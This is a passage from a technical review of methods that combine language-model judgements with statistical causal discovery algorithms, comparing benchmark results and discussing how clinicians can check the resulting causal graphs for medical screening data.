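Shan and Zhou tested the method on a medical benchmark with 20 variables and 400 time points, using priors from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen true arrow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one. AUROC was 0.583 with the models' priors and 0.494 without a prior. PCMCI+, an established algorithm for time series that uses no prior, scored 0.540.

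A score of 0.583 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers attribute only 0.021 of the gain to the content of the models' answers, and the rest to how the method handles a prior. Even a prior derived from the true graph reached only 0.587, so better medical knowledge would hardly have improved this result.

Their simulations show more clearly how learned trust limits damage. It scored 0.162 higher than full trust when only 30% of the prior's entries were right, and practically the same when 90% were right. Replacing the soft prior with hard constraints lowered AUROC by 0.156 when 60% of the entries were right. A soft prior can still do some harm, though. In another simulation, averaged over several levels of prior accuracy, the version with no prior scored 0.920 and the version with learned trust scored 0.907.

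Shan and Zhou prove an upper limit on the expected harm, and this limit shrinks as the number of time points grows. But it concerns how well the fitted model accounts for the data, so it doesn't rule out a reversed arrow that fits equally well. If two graphs fit the data equally, even a small difference in penalty can determine which is selected. A soft prior therefore gives little protection against errors that the data can't reveal.

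The main version of the method is for time series, where this month's blood pressure can't affect last month's BMI. Screening data are often cross-sectional, with one set of measurements per person taken at about the same time, so timing can't rule out either direction. Shan and Zhou also adapted the method to cross-sectional data. With a prior that was only 40% accurate, this version scored 0.34 higher than NOTEARS, an algorithm that uses no prior. That is encouraging, but nobody has tested it on screening records with a prior from a language model.

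### Answers that the data can defeat

Statistical tests can be wrong too, so a method needs a way to handle conflicts between test results and a model's answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) uses argumentation, a form of logic that identifies which statements conflict and looks for a compatible set.

In the paper's example, education and race both affect occupation. The tests correctly show that education and race are independent, but they also wrongly show that the two are independent among people with the same occupation. Because occupation is a collider, the two findings can't both be true alongside the other test results. The method drops the least credible results one by one until the rest fit a loop-free graph, which is the true graph here.

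Li and Russo asked Gemini 2.5 Flash five times which arrows the graph must contain and which it can't, and kept only the answers that appeared in all five replies. A required arrow counts only if the statistical tests have left a link between the two variables. The model can therefore choose the direction of a link but can't add one or restore one that the tests removed.

This protection is limited because the method treats every answer it accepts as fact and resolves conflicts by discarding test results. When the model's answers were poor and the retained test results were good, adding the answers lowered F1 by 0.122 on average.

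The main test used 54 random graphs, whose variables and arrows came from cause-and-effect statements collected from the web. A model could know the individual statements but was very unlikely to have memorised a whole graph. The table shows average F1 scores. The last two columns show results for a variant of PC, with and without the same answers applied as ordinary hard constraints.

| Variables | Argumentation, no model | Argumentation with model | PC variant, no model | PC variant with model |
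|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.653 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| 15 | 0.632 | 0.654 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

The model's answers helped both methods, but much less on larger graphs. With 15 variables, ordinary constraints did slightly better than argumentation, partly because wrong test results had removed links that the model could have directed correctly. The setup also favoured the model, because another language model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph. These descriptions often improved the answers but could also mislead the model. When it was given only the variable names, the worst average loss was only 0.013.

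### Scoring each disputed arrow

The method in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, called LLM-CR, gives neither source the final word. GPT-4o draws one graph and GES, an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring graph, draws another. Arrows that appear in both go straight into the result. Every disputed arrow gets a score:

S = 0.40 × fit + 0.25 × dependence + 0.35 × judgement

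Fit is the improvement in BIC from adding the arrow. Dependence measures how much of the remaining relationship the arrow explains, including curved relationships that a linear method misses. Judgement is GPT-4o's support for the arrow, adjusted by semantic entropy so unstable answers count for less. The method puts the three on a common scale and accepts the arrow if S is positive and the arrow does not create a loop.

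Suppose age → diastolic pressure scores 1.2 for fit, 0.4 for dependence and −1.0 for the language model's judgement, which is strongly against the arrow. Then S = 0.48 + 0.10 − 0.35 = 0.23, and the arrow stays despite the negative judgement. If the sample spans the age at which diastolic pressure starts to fall, fit might be only 0.2. S would then be −0.17, and the model's error would remove a true arrow.

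Standardising the components to a common scale usually sets the average of each to zero, so a positive S shows only that an arrow scores better than the average disputed arrow. The method would therefore probably accept some disputed arrows even if all of them were false.

The table compares F1 for LLM-CR and for the two sources it combines. GPT-4o had descriptions of the variables.

| Graph | GES alone | GPT-4o alone | LLM-CR |
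|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.978 |
| Milk filtration | 0.588 | 0.718 | 0.871 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.335 | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Gait | 0.786 | 0.257 | 0.683 |

On four graphs, combining GPT-4o with GES worked much better than using either alone. On the gait graph, GPT-4o did badly and the combination was worse than GES alone, so the scoring only limited the damage. Removing the adjustment for semantic entropy lowered F1 from 0.881 to 0.741 on the Alzheimer's graph, but only from 0.805 to 0.783 on the cerebral palsy graph. These graphs have 5 to 11 variables, about as many as a screening dataset.

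LLM-CR also identified lung cancer patients in hospital records with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.645 for the next best method. Symptoms and other effects of a disease can predict it as well as causes can, so this result isn't evidence that the graph's arrows are right.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*CauTion* tests the language model to determine how much to trust it. The method first runs PC, GES and a Bayesian search called CaMML, and accepts whatever all three agree on. It then asks the language model about up to 30 of the agreed pairs, and measures separately how often the answers are right about whether an arrow exists and about its direction. The method estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing its results with those of the others.

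If the model's estimated accuracy is m and the algorithms' is a, the model's share of the vote on a disputed pair is

α = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³].

Subtracting 0.5 gives zero weight to a source that does no better than guessing, and cubing gives the better source much more weight. With m = 0.8 and a = 0.9, α is 0.027/0.091, or about 0.30. Suppose two of three equally reliable algorithms draw an arrow and the model rejects it. Support for the arrow is then 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47, just under half, so the method leaves the arrow out. If m were 0.75, support would be 0.54 even if the model rejected the arrow. The model's answer couldn't change the result, so the method wouldn't query it.

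*CauTion* includes Takayama and colleagues' procedure in its comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model. The table shows the structural Hamming distance on six public graphs, with 5,000 simulated records each.

| Graph | Variables | PC | GES | Takayama and colleagues' procedure | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 25 | 22 | 20 | 13 |
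| Water | 32 | 55 | 47 | 53 | 39 |
| Alarm | 37 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Barley | 48 | 56 | 54 | 57 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 72 | 40 | 69 | 28 |

Takayama and colleagues' procedure was usually only slightly better than PC, and GES without a language model beat it on five of the six graphs. Choosing a better algorithm may therefore help more than adding a model's answers to a weaker one. CauTion had the lowest or joint-lowest distance on every graph. It also came first on a newly built graph about airport delays, with a distance of 2 against 5 for the next best methods, so memorising benchmarks doesn't explain all of its success.

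The weak point is the assumption that the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Algorithms tend to agree when an effect is strong or clearly absent, and textbooks may also describe these pairs most clearly. Disputed pairs are more likely to involve weak effects, indirect effects or directions that can't be determined from the data. *CauTion* matches the share of arrows in its test questions to the estimated share among disputed pairs, but it can't match the difficulty of those pairs.

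On Alarm and Win95pts, letting the model settle every disputed pair worked worse than a majority vote among the algorithms. The researchers conclude that the assumption overestimates the model's reliability on these pairs. The full method still did better than both alternatives, so a rough estimate of reliability can be useful even if it is too high.

Small graphs also provide few test questions. On the five-variable Cancer graph, the algorithms agreed on 3 of 10 pairs. The same share of the 21 screening pairs would be about six. A model that got all six right could still have an error rate of up to 39%, since a model with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

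### The model proposes and the data choose

Komarasamy and colleagues used the language model to propose whole graphs and the data to choose among them:

1. GPT-5.2 proposes seven graphs, each combining the arrows from five replies.
2. A version of BIC scores each graph on the records of 3,856 women.
3. GPT-5.2 sees the seven best graphs so far and proposes another. This step runs five times, with a new score each time.
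4. The final graph combines the arrows of the seven best graphs.

On the pregnancy data, this reduced the average number of wrong conclusions about interventions from 8.8 to zero. On the Alarm graph, the average fell from 205.7 to 139.8, but the structural Hamming distance rose from 48.2 to 66.0 because the graph gained many false arrows.

The data do little to exclude arrows here, because the method keeps seven of only twelve graphs, and an arrow in any of those seven can enter the final graph. This suits the researchers' aim of finding plausible hypotheses, since they consider a missed cause worse than an extra one. An analyst who wanted to act on the graph would still have to check the extra arrows, as the researchers' obstetrician did.

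Using the data to revise GPT-5.2's graph made the pregnancy result worse. When a standard search edited the graph one arrow at a time, the number of wrong conclusions rose from 8.8 to 21.0 because the search deleted true arrows. Only 3.8% of the women, about 147, had gestational diabetes, so the evidence for a single arrow could easily be too weak for the search to keep it.

The researchers also randomly changed 20%, 40% or 60% of the values in simulated Alarm data, and the number of wrong conclusions stayed almost the same. They present this as robustness to noise. It could also mean that the data had little influence and the model's prior knowledge determined most of the graph.

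*CAUSALGUARD* (2026) estimates an effect from several candidate graphs rather than choosing one first. A language model gives each arrow a probability, and the method draws candidate graphs from these probabilities, removes arrows that fail independence tests, and weights the graphs by BIC and the model's probabilities. It then estimates the effect with the adjustment each graph requires and takes the weighted average. If one graph gives an effect of 0.20 with a weight of 0.7 and another gives 0.32 with a weight of 0.3, the average is 0.236. The gap between the two estimates shows that the answer depends on the graph.

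*CAUSALGUARD* also calculates an interval around the average. The interval's guarantee applies to the weighted quantity the method calculates, which approaches the true effect only under further conditions. One is that the weight concentrates on valid adjustments, so the method can't help if every candidate graph lacks the same confounder.

### Should the model decide anything?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model should not influence which arrows exist or where they point, whether through hard constraints or soft priors. They would let a model only help an algorithm search, for example by suggesting graphs to try, and would use the data alone to choose the final graph.

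Their theoretical argument is that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph makes each variable depend only on its direct causes. In "because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", the model uses "rained" to predict "carefully", although the wet ground fully explains the careful walking. The argument shows that training on text doesn't guarantee causal knowledge, but a model can still learn a true causal statement by predicting its words, so its answers aren't necessarily wrong.

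They also object to adding a language model's prior to a statistical score, because the two numbers may be on different scales. But Bayes' theorem allows this sum if both terms are logarithms of proper probabilities. The objection is therefore strongest when a model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right, which is common.

A mistaken soft prior can change the graph learned from a small dataset but be harmless in a large one. GPT-4 gave age → diastolic pressure a probability of 0.001, which adds ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9, to the score of a graph with that arrow. Suppose the true partial correlation is 0.1. With 1,000 records, the data add about 5.0 and the usual penalty for an extra arrow subtracts 3.5. The total is −5.4, so the method wrongly omits the arrow. With 123,151 records, the data add about 619, which far outweighs the prior, and the method includes the arrow.

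Wu and colleagues tested soft priors with GPT-4 on 14 small public datasets. When the prompts contained redundant and partly wrong text from sources such as Wikipedia, most of GPT-4's errors remained in the graph. Better prompts reduced the errors, but the researchers attribute this to their own editing of the prompts, not to the soft prior. They also warn that some published successes depend on prompts that contain the answers, which was true of Sng and colleagues' retrieval test.

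Hybrid methods often do better than algorithms alone. LLM-CR beat GES on four of five graphs, CauTion matched or beat every algorithm on six graphs, and adding PC to a model's graph improved the result on the Alzheimer's data. These tests mostly used simulated records without hidden confounders, and several used graphs that a model may have memorised. But Li and Russo found gains on graphs that no model could have memorised in full, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

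Excluding the model also leaves a practical problem. If two graphs fit equally well, the data can't distinguish BMI → HbA1c from its reverse, but a health service planning a weight-loss programme needs to know the direction, so someone has to judge it. The search that Wu and colleagues recommend doesn't fully exclude the model either, because it starts by removing pairs of variables that the model rates as very unlikely to be causally related. Unless the search later restores such a pair, the model's rating in effect rules out an arrow between the two variables.

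### What to ask a clinician

Expert review can begin before the model is used on open questions. Takayama and colleagues advise first testing the model on effects that the graph must include. The test should also include reversed, indirect and absent effects, because a model that always answers "yes" would pass a test of only true effects. Getting 30 out of 30 correct rules out error rates above about 10%, while ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 out of 59. The test questions also need to be as hard as the real ones, or the result will be too optimistic, like CauTion's estimate.

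Reading the explanations can reveal errors that the probabilities don't show. For example, a reader could have noticed that GPT-4 called the effect of age on HbA1c plausible and then rejected it. A clinician can also check whether the explanation fits the people in the dataset, such as by mentioning statins when it discusses LDL.

A fluent explanation can persuade a clinician too, so it is safer to record the clinician's own answer before showing the explanation. In the pregnancy study, asking the obstetrician to also review arrows the method had rejected would have shown how readily she or he accepted plausible suggestions, and might have revealed effects the method had missed.

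Nobody can review every pair in a large graph. At two minutes per pair, the 21 pairs among 7 variables would take 42 minutes, but the 1,225 pairs among 50 variables would take about 41 hours. A clinician's time is probably best spent on pairs of these kinds:

- pairs where the model and the data disagree, such as BMI and HbA1c in the screening data
- pairs where the model's answer changes with the prompt or the explanation
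- pairs that would change the effect estimate the hospital plans to use

An analyst can find pairs of the last kind by removing or reversing each arrow in turn and recalculating the effect. In the earlier three-variable example, removing age → HbA1c raised the estimated effect of BMI from 0.20 to 0.32, so that arrow is worth checking before those that barely change the estimate.

Sending a clinician only the pairs of variables on which the algorithms disagree saves a lot of work, but it misses any errors in the pairs on which they agree. On the Alarm graph in *CauTion*, the algorithms disagreed on 23 of 666 pairs, and only about one of the agreed pairs was wrong. On the Water graph, they disagreed on 31 of 496 pairs, but about 34 of the 465 agreed pairs (7.3%) were wrong. Even a clinician who settled every disputed pair correctly would have missed those errors. Checking 30 agreed pairs at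 random would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one, which would have shown the researchers that agreement was unreliable.

### Errors that survive every check

Some errors produce no disagreement between the algorithm and the language model. Age affects diastolic pressure, but in the 1,000 screening records DirectLiNGAM found that arrow in only 31% of resamples, and GPT-4 firmly rejected the effect when given no statistics. A method that looks for disagreements could easily treat these results as agreement that no arrow exists, and the clinician would then never see the pair.

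A reversed arrow can also go undetected if it fits the data as well as the true one and medical texts repeat the mistake. The language model learns the mistake from those texts, retrieval finds it there, and the clinician may have learned it from them too.

Hidden confounders are a problem for the whole graph. Every judgement in the matrix concerns two recorded variables, so even with 42 correct answers, the analysis can't adjust for smoking or medication if the dataset doesn't include them. A clinician may identify the missing variable, but the hospital still has to measure it.

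Correcting these errors requires different data. Repeated screening visits can show whether changes in BMI come before changes in HbA1c, although something else might still cause both. A randomised trial of a weight-loss programme can show whether the programme lowers HbA1c, without relying on output from the model or the algorithm, or on the clinician's opinion.
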